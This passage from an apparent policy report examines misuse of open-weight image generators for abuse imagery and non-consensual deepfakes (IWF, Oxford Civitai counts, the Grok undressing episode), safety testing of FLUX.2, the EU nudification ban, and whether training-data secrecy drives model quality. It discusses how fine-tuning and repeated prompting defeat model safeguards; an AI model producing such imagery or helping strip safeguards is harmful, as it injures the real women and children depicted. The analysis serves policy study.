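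These numbers are a poor guide to how much material offenders produce. If both yearly totals include videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. It seems unlikely that offenders made so many fewer images while the tools were improving. The IWF cautions in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, which may well explain part of the increase.

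The foundation's observations about tools are more useful for judging marginal risk. Its analysts call open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run on a private computer with no moderation. Offenders on some dark-web forums fear that the company behind an online service such as xAI's Grok Imagine could identify them, so they warn one another against such services, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them for abuse. For these offenders, a closed service is a poor substitute for downloadable weights, so withholding the weights would have made a difference.

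Some of the models offenders share would be hard to imagine on a commercial service. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, including some trained to depict known victims of abuse. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have shared free models trained on images of her abuse as a small child.

This evidence comes from communities that care a great deal about anonymity, and other offenders may behave differently. The foundation also worries about apps that need no technical skill. It can't tell from its observations what share of the 8,029 items came from open models, and much of the trade takes place on encrypted networks that it can't see.

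### Models made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted modified versions of open models that anyone could download, rather than the pictures made with them. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves.

Researchers first collected every model version that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded these 34,439 versions almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

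The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. Flux is the model family that Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024. About 2,080 of the versions were meant to depict identifiable people, including 29% of the Flux versions and 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions. Of the people depicted, 96% were women.

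Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in the month Flux came out and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. This suggests that a better open model can add to misuse even when older ones are freely available. But techniques for adapting models cheaply were spreading at the same time and may also explain the increase.

A model that can draw an actress is not itself NCII. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to disclose what their models were for. Download counts are also hard to interpret, since a downloaded model may never be used or may produce thousands of pictures. The figures also exclude models shared in private groups.

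Hawkins and colleagues did not compare open models with closed services, so their study doesn't show how many of these people would otherwise have used something else. But closed services normally keep control of the model and can refuse a request. A person with one of these files has a generator made to depict one particular woman, and no company sees how they use it.

#### What the hosting sites removed

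Both sites had rules that could have kept many of these models out. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found almost 200 such versions there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's narrower rules covered suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but did not clearly forbid a model that could produce them, as long as its sample pictures were innocent.

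Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for CSAM and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site that were designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. They take this as a sign that removal can work when a site actively enforces a rule, which seems right, although uploaders may also have gone elsewhere.

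Removing a few accounts could have taken down many of the celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. However, IWF points out that the files are small and work offline, so people can keep sharing them privately. Removal is therefore likely to deter casual users much more than committed offenders.

Governments are also starting to target the custom models. When the IWF's report came out in March 2026, a British bill to criminalise making, possessing or supplying an image generator for CSAM was close to becoming law, and the EU was negotiating similar rules. Such laws leave general-purpose models available, so they are the kind of defence that Kapoor and colleagues had considered feasible.

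### Grok

Closed services can also produce abusive images in huge numbers. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 the social network X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. People used it to undress women in photos and put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026)). About 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million in total. The group estimated that about 23,000 showed children.

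With a random sample of that size, the 65% figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures, so its margin of error is wider, at roughly 4,500 either way. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the program that classified the images.

The definition matters more than the sampling. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*) and did not assess whether the people shown had agreed (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so three million is not a count of NCII. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images from nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. Even if only a small fraction of these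 met a strict definition of NCII, there would still be many victims.

The 3 million figure for Grok is an estimate of public posts under a broad definition, while the 8,029 figure counts items that trained analysts individually judged to show child abuse. Neither includes pictures that people make and keep on their own computers. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Grok did more harm than open models.

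The Grok episode does show that keeping weights private gives a company the means to prevent abuse but doesn't ensure that it will use them. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 suggest that a closed service can do much better. Grok was also unusually convenient for abusers because the photographs, the tool and the audience were all on the same website.

X could restrict the feature for every user after release, which the developer of a downloadable model cannot do. It limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. These changes did not remove the images already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after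 the posts had gone. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation that October.

### Black Forest Labs' safety tests

Developers can't recall open weights, but they can try to make them harder to misuse before release. In February 2026 Black Forest Labs reported considerable success in doing this with its FLUX.2 family. It filtered pornography and, with the IWF's help, known abuse images out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress their ability to make NCII and CSAM.

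The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test five FLUX.2 models before release, along with leading open-weight models from other developers. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts designed to produce prohibited images, some accompanied by an uploaded picture. To identify NCII, human reviewers considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they looked at apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive content.

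Black Forest Labs drew two main results from these tests:

- Fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the company's own models.
- The released models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The smaller models, which the company expects most people to run at home, did best. Cinder's later tests suggested that ordinary moderation of prompts and images could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but anyone running a private copy can leave out the moderation.

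The test seems well designed for comparing models as their developers released them. But Black Forest Labs published the failure rates only relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a reader can't tell whether FLUX.2 produced a prohibited image for one prompt in 20 or one in 2,000. The company also commissioned the test and published it to promote its approach.

The difference matters because users can try again. If a model's rate of producing prohibited images fell from 50% of attempts to 5%, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success would rise from 5 to 59. That would discourage someone acting on impulse, but not someone willing to spend an evening trying. In practice, a few prompts may work every time, in which case a user only has to find one of them.

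No evidence yet shows that the gains survive fine-tuning by users. Black Forest Labs says the tests could not directly measure this. It expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, because this will take more skill, data and computing. That is possible. Fine-tuning largely undid the data filtering that Creţu and colleagues tested, but they did not test the later suppression that FLUX.2 also received.

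This gap is serious because the evidence from IWF and Oxford is mostly about models that people had fine-tuned. A fair test would fine-tune each developer's model by the same amount, under legal supervision, and then repeat Cinder's prompts. Such a study may become easier to arrange, since IWF says the British government is introducing a power that would let bodies like IWF test AI models.

Black Forest Labs says its tests assess marginal risk, and it compares FLUX.2 with other open-weight models. By that standard, a model with fewer vulnerabilities may add very little risk. Hawkins and colleagues' figures for the first Flux models are a reason for caution, because people adopted those models to depict real women when Stable Diffusion was already available. A more realistic model could add risk even if it refuses more often.

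### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU has since adopted a rule that applies to both open and closed models. After the outcry over Grok, it agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

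The law mainly covers what people do with a system and what its provider allows. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nobody may use an AI system to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not offer a system intended for either use. If a general system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, a company may offer it only if the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

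The phrase about modification matters for open weights. A developer could break the rule if its model produces such images as soon as someone downloads it, but probably would not if the model first needs extensive retraining. The rule seems to directly cover anyone who publishes a version built to produce them. The regulation's introductory text also says that the corrective steps expected of a provider should take account of how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases.

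The ban doesn't cover some of the behaviour that prompted it. The ban on intimate images covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it would not normally apply to pictures of adults in bikinis, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate included in its count of 3 million. The AI Act also doesn't normally treat a person using software privately, outside work, as a "deployer" with legal duties. Criminal law will probably matter more for somebody running a downloaded model at home.

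In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for full enforcement of rules that also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Other pages commonly showed a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. These findings are good evidence of a problem, but they don't establish which models people used.

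The Commission is still working out how to apply the ban and is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Weights and training data

Open weights very probably add to abuse. The best evidence is that some offenders refuse to use closed services, and that people have published tens of thousands of models for depicting particular individuals. Nobody has measured how much open weights add, and Grok shows that a closed service isn't necessarily safer. Whether a new release adds to abuse depends on how much the model improves on those already in circulation and how well its safeguards withstand fine-tuning. Staged release would give a developer time to assess this.

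Very little of this bears on whether developers should disclose their training data. The people who made the celebrity models started from weights and supplied their own pictures of the person they wanted to depict, so they did not need to know what the original model was trained on. People adapted both Stability AI's early models, which came with a public list of training data, and Black Forest Labs' Flux models, which did not. In the Oxford sample, they adapted Flux more often. The two families differ in many other ways, but keeping the training data secret evidently did not prevent this use.

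People often call all these models "open source" in public debate, which blurs the distinction between releasing weights and disclosing code or training data. IWF, for example, describes open-source models as ones whose code is public, although offenders can work offline because the weights are downloadable. A government that discouraged openness in general could end up with less information about training data without reducing the number of models available for misuse.

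Unlike a description of the training data, the pictures themselves could supply material for fine-tuning if they included sexual images or photographs of identifiable people. A description could even help with safety. The EU regulation lists data cleaning among the safeguards a provider might use, and outsiders could judge that cleaning better if developers published how many pictures they removed and how they found them.

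## Whether leading models owe their quality to undisclosed data

If leading image generators are better mainly because they were trained on pictures nobody else has, a company that hides its sources is protecting something valuable, and a paper that credits the improvement to a new network design may be wrong. If the advantage comes mainly from captions, design and tuning, a list of sources would give rivals little, and researchers could do useful work on public pictures.

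Developers disagree about whether leading models owe their quality to undisclosed data. A Hugging Face article introducing MONET says that secret training data, rather than secret techniques, holds open research back. Zeng and colleagues, who built i1 at Princeton, conclude that a competitive model doesn't need inaccessible data. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes Baidu's private pictures as low in quality and attributes the model's strength to better selection and captions. However, nobody outside Baidu can check how much the pictures contributed.

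### Earlier models trained on open pictures

Researchers have trained image generators on freely usable pictures since at least 2023, when CommonCanvas introduced a diffusion model trained on Creative Commons images from Flickr. Another AI model wrote the captions. Aubin and colleagues later reused about 11 million of these images in MONET. In 2024, Public Domain 12M added a stored collection of public-domain pictures.

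Other groups tested how little data or money is enough to train an image generator. Sehwag and colleagues trained one from scratch on what they called a micro-budget. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) reports that generators trained only on ImageNet beat models ten times larger that had trained on 1,000 times as much data. The paper presents this as an experiment to challenge assumptions about scale, not as a replacement for large models.

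*Alchemist* (2025) used a trained generator to estimate which public pictures would be most useful for fine-tuning, and selected 3,350 of them. Fine-tuning on these pictures substantially improved five public models. Some of a leading model's quality could therefore come from a few thousand well-chosen pictures, although all five models had already been trained on far larger sets.

Training on licensed pictures also has commercial appeal, as with Bria's FIBO. In *oboro*, Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) describe a generator for Japanese anime studios, whose audiences may object to AI trained on unlicensed work. They used only pictures that were in the public domain, carried a full copyright waiver or came with explicit permission for training. This left them with far fewer pictures than LAION offers, so they designed a network to learn from less data. They still used a text encoder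 that Google had trained on web text, and the autoencoder from FLUX, whose training data Black Forest Labs has not disclosed.

Until 2026, fully open models remained far behind the leading ones. Zeng and colleagues note that most open models used the same few public datasets, and that their developers had hardly studied how to balance them. Outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from the training images or from how developers used them in training.

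### One change at a time

The i1 study, from June 2026, is the most thorough attempt to separate the two. Zeng and colleagues first trained a baseline generator with 0.89 billion weights, at 256 × 256 pixels, for 500,000 steps of 512 images each. This took 31 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips. They then retrained it with one change at a time, such as a different text encoder or different captions, and compared the scores. Each test modified the original baseline, so no result depended on an earlier change. After more than 300 experiments and 700,000 chip-hours, they combined the best choices in a model with 3 billion weights.

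They scored most of these experiments on three benchmarks, all graded by an AI model that can interpret images. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench test whether a picture matches a detailed prompt, and PRISM-Bench also grades how good the picture looks. LongText-Bench tests whether the generator can correctly write long passages of text in a picture.

Zeng and colleagues' method matters because it showed that most of the gain from adding a second text encoder came from the extra adapter, a small network that translates an encoder's numbers for the diffusion network. Many recent generators use two or more encoders, and adding a second one to the baseline raised its LongText score from 0.211 to 0.303. When they instead supplied the same encoder's output twice, through two separate adapters, the score was 0.309. With one shared adapter it was only 0.225. A single larger adapter then raised the score to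 0.414.

All of these models used the same training pictures, yet the score nearly doubled from the first to the last. Someone who compared only those two could easily have wrongly attributed the gain to better data.

### What the data experiments found

The baseline used 12 public datasets with 168 million images.

| Kind of image | Datasets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | YFCC100M, ImageNet-22K, Megalith, Places365, RedCaps, iNaturalist, Pexels | 141.7 million |
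| Output of other image generators | FLUX-Reason-6M, GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, Midjourney v6 | 8.7 million |
| Made for teaching models to write | RenderedText, TextAtlas | 17.4 million |

Zeng and colleagues had five models from Alibaba's Qwen family caption the same ImageNet pictures, and the choice of captioner substantially changed how well the resulting generator followed prompts. With expanded prompts, a generator trained only on long captions scored 0.73 on GenEval, compared with 0.60 for one trained only on short captions. *Lens* (2026) similarly reports that, of three small models of identical design, the one trained on dense captions produced the best pictures.

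The proportions of the datasets also mattered. YFCC100M supplied 98 million of the 168 million images, so it dominated the baseline's training. When Zeng and colleagues dropped iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and drew equally from the remaining datasets, the LongText score rose from 0.211 to 0.384 and the PRISM score from 56.4 to 58.7. They then tried giving each dataset in turn three or five times its share, but none of these mixtures did better overall than equal shares.

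In these experiments, the simplest mixture, which any rival would try early, worked about as well as any other. This counts against the trade-secret argument, which assumes that exact proportions are expensive to discover. The result may not hold for a company with hundreds of uneven sources or a much larger model.

The number of different pictures mattered least. Zeng and colleagues cut each dataset to a random sample and kept the length of training the same, so each picture appeared more often.

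| Different images in training | Average appearances of each | DPG | PRISM | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1 million | 3 | 85.56 | 58.7 | 0.384 |
| 11.0 million | 23 | 85.34 | 57.7 | 0.384 |
| 4.4 million | 58 | 84.67 | 57.7 | 0.382 |
| 1.1 million | 233 | 84.71 | 57.4 | 0.349 |

A developer evidently doesn't need billions of pictures to build a generator that follows prompts fairly well. But these benchmarks don't check for copied training pictures, and repeating pictures during training makes copying more likely. They also reveal little about whether a generator can draw an unusual plant or an obscure building, which may appear only in the larger set.

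The kind of picture in the training data affected how well models rendered text more than the number of pictures did. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset, only the one trained on TextAtlas could render text at all well. Private collections may be most useful for this purpose, because posters, slides and other designed images are scarce in public data. The private part of the *Lens* training set includes such images. Alibaba classes about 27% of Qwen-Image's pictures as design, while Aubin and colleagues put the share in MONET at about 9%. The two teams sorted their pictures differently, however.

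### How close i1 comes to the leading models

Zeng and colleagues compared the finished i1 with other models on five benchmarks. The table shows their scores converted to percentages and adds the average of the five.

| Model | Weights | GenEval | DPG | PRISM | CVTG-2K | LongText | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 3 billion | 84 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 83.7 |
| BLIP3o-NEXT, tuned for text | 3 billion | 86 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 15.3 | 54.2 |
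| FLUX.1 [dev] | 12 billion | 66 | 83.8 | 65.1 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| HiDream-I1 | 17 billion | 83 | 85.9 | 66.1 | 77.4 | 54.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 87 | 88.3 | 73.9 | 82.9 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT Image 1 | Not disclosed | 84 | 85.2 | None | 85.7 | 95.6 | None |
| Seedream 3.0 | Not disclosed | 84 | 88.3 | None | 59.2 | 89.6 | None |

i1 beats FLUX.1 [dev] and HiDream-I1 on all five benchmarks with far fewer weights. Its average is 29.5 points above that of BLIP3o-NEXT, the best earlier fully open model, by the team's own calculation. Nearly nine-tenths of that lead comes from CVTG-2K and LongText, which both test writing. On the other three benchmarks i1 leads by about six points on average. The headline number therefore mostly reflects one skill that earlier open models almost entirely lacked.

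GPT Image 1 and Seedream 3.0 are the only closed models in the comparison. Both date from 2025, neither has a PRISM score, and Zeng and colleagues took the two models' other scores from earlier papers. The comparison leaves out GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and the open-weight FLUX.2. On their project page, Zeng and colleagues call i1 competitive with "leading open-weight models", which fairly describes its scores against models from 2025.

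The scores also leave out much of what people mean by quality. Software graded every picture, mainly for whether it contained the right objects and words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that i1's pictures are still "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality" to those of models such as Qwen-Image. The model sometimes distorts faces and hands in pictures of groups, and in one example it drew an impossible reflection in a car mirror.

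The instructions for the language model that expands i1's prompts call for clear gaps between objects so that "object detection mechanisms can isolate them". This is more useful for passing an automatic test than for making an attractive picture. To check whether rewriting gave i1 an unfair advantage, the team gave the same rewritten prompts to Lumina-Image 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and neither improved substantially. The result is reassuring, but neither model is among i1's strongest rivals.

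Public pictures and a careful recipe were enough to bring a small model close to Qwen-Image at following prompts and writing text. It is still unknown whether they are enough to produce equally good-looking pictures.

### Tracing one training picture

i1's training pictures are public, but many of them came from models whose training pictures are not. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, says that this has rapidly become a dominant way to build datasets: researchers treat closed models as "black-box teachers" and collect their output.

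Anyone can download the pictures in FLUX-Reason-6M and read their captions. With equal shares for 11 datasets, each picture would have appeared about 16 times in i1's first stage of training, but most of what went into the picture itself came from elsewhere.

| Part of the example | Source | Where disclosure stops |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | A FLUX model | Black Forest Labs has not published FLUX's training pictures |
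| The captions | One from the dataset, four from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL | Alibaba has not released the captioner's full training set |
| The numbers that represent a caption | Google's T5Gemma text encoder | Google has not released the encoder's full training set |
| The compressed picture | The FLUX.2 autoencoder | Black Forest Labs has published no list of sources |

A photographer could search all of i1's datasets without finding her photograph and still not know whether it had influenced i1. If Black Forest Labs trained FLUX on it, i1 may have learned something from it through FLUX. The effect of one photograph would probably be tiny, but only Black Forest Labs could tell her whether there was any.

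The combined effect could be much larger. Pictures from other generators make up only about 5% of the 168 million, but giving each dataset an equal share raises that to 27% in the first stage of training and 60% in the last, at 1,024 pixels. Few public datasets contain enough large pictures, and RedCaps is the only collection of photographs among the five datasets that Zeng and colleagues used in the last stage. Over all of i1's training, the three synthetic datasets supplied about 29% of the pictures, counting repeats.

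#### How much the synthetic pictures helped

When Zeng and colleagues removed the synthetic datasets from the baseline, its PRISM score fell. Those datasets may have raised the score partly because they resembled the test, since half of the PRISM-Bench prompts originally came from one of them, FLUX-Reason-6M. The shared prompts had been taken out of the dataset, and Zeng and colleagues found no exact matches, but their search doesn't rule out paraphrases or a shared style.

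Synthetic pictures seem less important for rendering text in images. The team trained a copy of i1's 256-pixel version at 512 pixels on photographs alone, and its LongText score improved about as much as with training on all the data. But the 256-pixel version had already learned from synthetic pictures, so this does not show that i1 could have done without them.

Aubin and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a smaller generator. They trained it on re-captioned ImageNet photographs mixed in different proportions with pictures from a FLUX.2 model. The FID (lower is better) was 8.1 with no synthetic pictures, 7.2 with 75% synthetic pictures, and 15.0 with only synthetic pictures. The generator trained only on synthetic pictures also produced much less varied output. Some output from a strong model can evidently help, as long as enough photographs remain in the training set.

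*LLaDA-Image* is more cautious about synthetic pictures. It reports that they can speed up early progress but warns that large amounts may pass on flaws and limit realism later, so 98% of its training images were real. If this is right, i1's visual weakness may be partly due to the synthetic pictures in its last stage, and the remedy would be more large public photographs rather than access to private collections.

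#### Replacing a borrowed part

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much a borrowed autoencoder contributes. They replaced the one from FLUX.2 with VA-VAE, which was trained on ImageNet. The DPG score rose slightly, from 84.66 to 85.07, and PRISM slipped from 56.4 to 55.5, but LongText fell from 0.211 to 0.126. VA-VAE visibly distorts small letters, possibly because ImageNet contains few pictures of text. The autoencoder trained on public data was therefore good enough for most pictures but poor at rendering text. Training one on public pictures of text might close the gap.

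They ran no comparable test for captions. All five captioners they tried came from the Qwen family, so their results show that a good captioner matters a great deal, but not whether one trained only on public data would be good enough.

### Models released since i1

In September 2026, *LLaDA-Image* released weights, training code and what it calls a fully open recipe. It describes its training images only as "web sources and curated image collections", which is too vague for anyone to collect the same ones. By the definition used here, it is an open-weight model with unusually good documentation.

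Halcyon, released in October, goes further than i1 by using no borrowed text encoder or autoencoder. Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, trained every part of it from scratch on Stanford's GPIC dataset and published the code and models. Halcyon's image tokenizer turns each 256-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000. The main network then learns to predict those tokens one at a time from the caption, much as a language model predicts the next word.

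The team also trained a diffusion model on the same pictures, using a text encoder from Alibaba. They compared the results with real photographs using a version of FID based on the DINOv2 network. The diffusion model scored 41.0, the Halcyon model with 1.6 billion weights scored 35.3, and the one with 4 billion scored 28.4. The two designs differ in many ways, so these scores alone do not show that what a text encoder has learned elsewhere is useless.

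A second experiment isolates the question better. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained two copies of one network design on GPIC. The first copy, which started from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, scored 47.8. The second started from random weights and scored 46.6. The small difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the language training helped. In this test, a developer could have left out all of that undisclosed text with no apparent loss of quality.

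Halcyon is still well behind i1 at following prompts. Its largest version scored 56.4% on GenEval and 77.9 on DPG-Bench, compared with i1's 84% and 86.7. The comparison is rough, because Halcyon works at a lower resolution and was trained for only one pass through its dataset. Its tokenizer also loses detail in small text.

Halcyon is not completely free of undisclosed data either. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, whose training data is undisclosed, to filter GPIC's pictures and write all the captions. Removing this last dependence would require a good captioner trained on public data, or 100 million captions written by people.

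### An experiment that would settle it

Comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of data from that of everything else. Let Q(d, r) be the quality of a model trained on data d with recipe r, where the recipe includes its size, captions and tuning. If C stands for a company's choices and P for public ones, then

Q(C, C) − Q(P, P) = [Q(C, C) − Q(P, C)] + [Q(P, C) − Q(P, P)]

The first bracket is the effect of the company's data, and the second is the effect of its recipe. Benchmarks of released models measure only the total on the left. Qwen-Image's average is 1.6 points above i1's. Alibaba's data could account for all of that gap, or it could add 10 points while Alibaba's recipe loses 8.4 points relative to i1's. The second possibility seems unlikely for a model with 20 billion weights, but the scores don't rule it out.

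The direct test is to train the same model design separately on a closed dataset and an open one. Aubin and colleagues ran a similar test by training one generator on MONET and on unfiltered pictures, but both sets came from open sources. Only the company that holds a closed dataset can train on it. Without releasing any pictures, the company could use i1's public code to train one model on its own pictures and another on public ones, and publish the scores.

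For a fair test, the company should use the same number of pictures, the same resolution and the same captioner for both datasets, and repeat each run because chance alone can change a score. A run of i1's baseline takes about 2,000 chip-hours, so five runs on each dataset would take about 20,000, or 3% of what the Princeton team used. The company should evaluate the results with both automatic benchmarks and people who don't know which model made which picture. The prompts should include posters and rare subjects, where a private collection is most likely to help.

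If training on the company's pictures gave clearly better results than training on public datasets for every kind of image, secrecy would protect a real advantage, and researchers would have good reason to distrust any paper that credits a new design without disclosing its data. If the results were better only for posters or rare subjects, public datasets would have a specific gap that somebody could pay to fill. If there were no difference, fear of lawsuits would be a more believable reason for hiding sources than fear of rivals.

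Zeng and colleagues tested no model much larger than 3 billion weights. Even if the comparison ended in a tie at this scale, a bigger model might learn more from a richer collection. To rule this out, the company would have to repeat the comparison at the size of the model it sells.

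## Whether required summaries tell people what was used

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of large image generators to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The summaries have revealed some facts that developers had withheld, but seldom the ones that the photographer with the frozen red boat would need.

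### Who has to publish a summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the summary from any company or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model and offers it in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Small academic generators probably fall below that threshold. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but still have to publish the summary.

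Three dates matter:

- On 2 August 2025 the duty began for new models.
- On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it.
- On 2 August 2027 it will extend to models that were already on the market before August 2025.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to work out which date applies to each of their models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney's version 7, for example, have until the later date.

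### What the template asks for

Developers must summarize their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission issued nine days before the duty began.

| Subject | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each kind of data. For images these are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion |
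| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether they are pictures, text, video or sound |
| Other private data | Names only if the public already knows them, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site and the most important domain names |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' material, and from which services |
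| Synthetic data | What kind, and which AI models made it |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The Commission counts a public dataset as "large" if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as images, that the developer trained on. For crawled data, developers have to list the 10% of domain names from which they took the most content. Smaller companies can list just the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

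#### What the Commission left out

The Commission tried to balance disclosure against trade secrets, so the form leaves out most of what a rival would want. Developers don't have to identify individual works or disclose exact sizes or proportions, their filter settings, or the names of companies that sold them data under confidential contracts. The size bands are wide enough to hide large differences. MONET's 103.8 million images and Bria's 479 million fall into the middle band, while the 1.3 billion pairs that Mage-Flow's developers kept and the 3 billion images behind MOSS-Image would both fall into the top one.

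The form also leaves out captions written by AI. In the instructions, included in Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission tells developers not to count AI-written descriptions of pictures as synthetic data. This gap is odd for image generators because the choice of captioning model affected the results of the i1 experiments much more than the number of different pictures did. The Commission asks about the number of pictures but not about the captioning model.

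Even if every developer followed the instructions perfectly, a photographer with a small website would have trouble learning from the summaries whether their pictures were used. A developer that collected pictures from a million domains would have to list only the 100,000 that supplied the most content, and a personal site with a few hundred photographs would almost certainly not be among them. The list would be more useful to somebody who posts on a large photo-sharing site.

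### Five summaries side by side

The table compares five companies' answers to the same questions, taken from Midjourney (2026), Black Forest Labs, Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra on more than a billion images, but the model produces text. OpenAI has published separate summaries for its image generators, and the details in those may differ.

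| | Midjourney V8 | FLUX.3 | FIBO | Firefly Image Model 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 479 million | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Large public datasets | None named | None named | None used | OpenImages v7 | Common Crawl, for text |
| Licensed pictures | Yes, sources unnamed | Yes, sources unnamed | All of them, sources unnamed | Yes, sources unnamed | "Partnerships", unnamed |
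| Websites | ".com, .org, and .net" | No crawling | No crawling | Flickr.com | Kinds of site only |
| Crawler's name | Withheld | No crawler | No crawler | No crawler | GPTBot |
| Users' pictures | Yes | Yes, with an opt-out | No | No | Yes, with an opt-out |
| AI-made pictures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Midjourney's column contains more information than the company had given before. When Stanford CRFM sought voluntary disclosure for its 2025 transparency index, it found nothing about how Midjourney acquired its data. Now that the law requires disclosure, Midjourney confirms that it used public datasets, licensed collections, other private data, crawlers, its users' prompts and pictures, and synthetic data.

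#### Websites and crawlers

The Commission asks for domain names, but Midjourney gives only the endings of web addresses: ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". If the photographer's address ends in .com, she can tell that Midjourney took material from at least one of the many millions of .com sites, but not whether it used hers.

Where the Commission asks for the crawler's name, Midjourney writes that "deals are bound by confidentiality obligations". That doesn't answer the question, though it may mean that another company does the crawling. The omission matters because Midjourney also says that its crawlers are designed to obey robots.txt, and a site owner can use that file to block a specific crawler only if she knows its name. Otherwise, she would have to block every crawler she hadn't specifically allowed, and could easily block a search engine that brings her customers.

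OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and publishes the IP addresses it uses. A site owner can block it and, if she has kept her server's records, search them for its past visits. But OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as technical repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals", instead of domain names.

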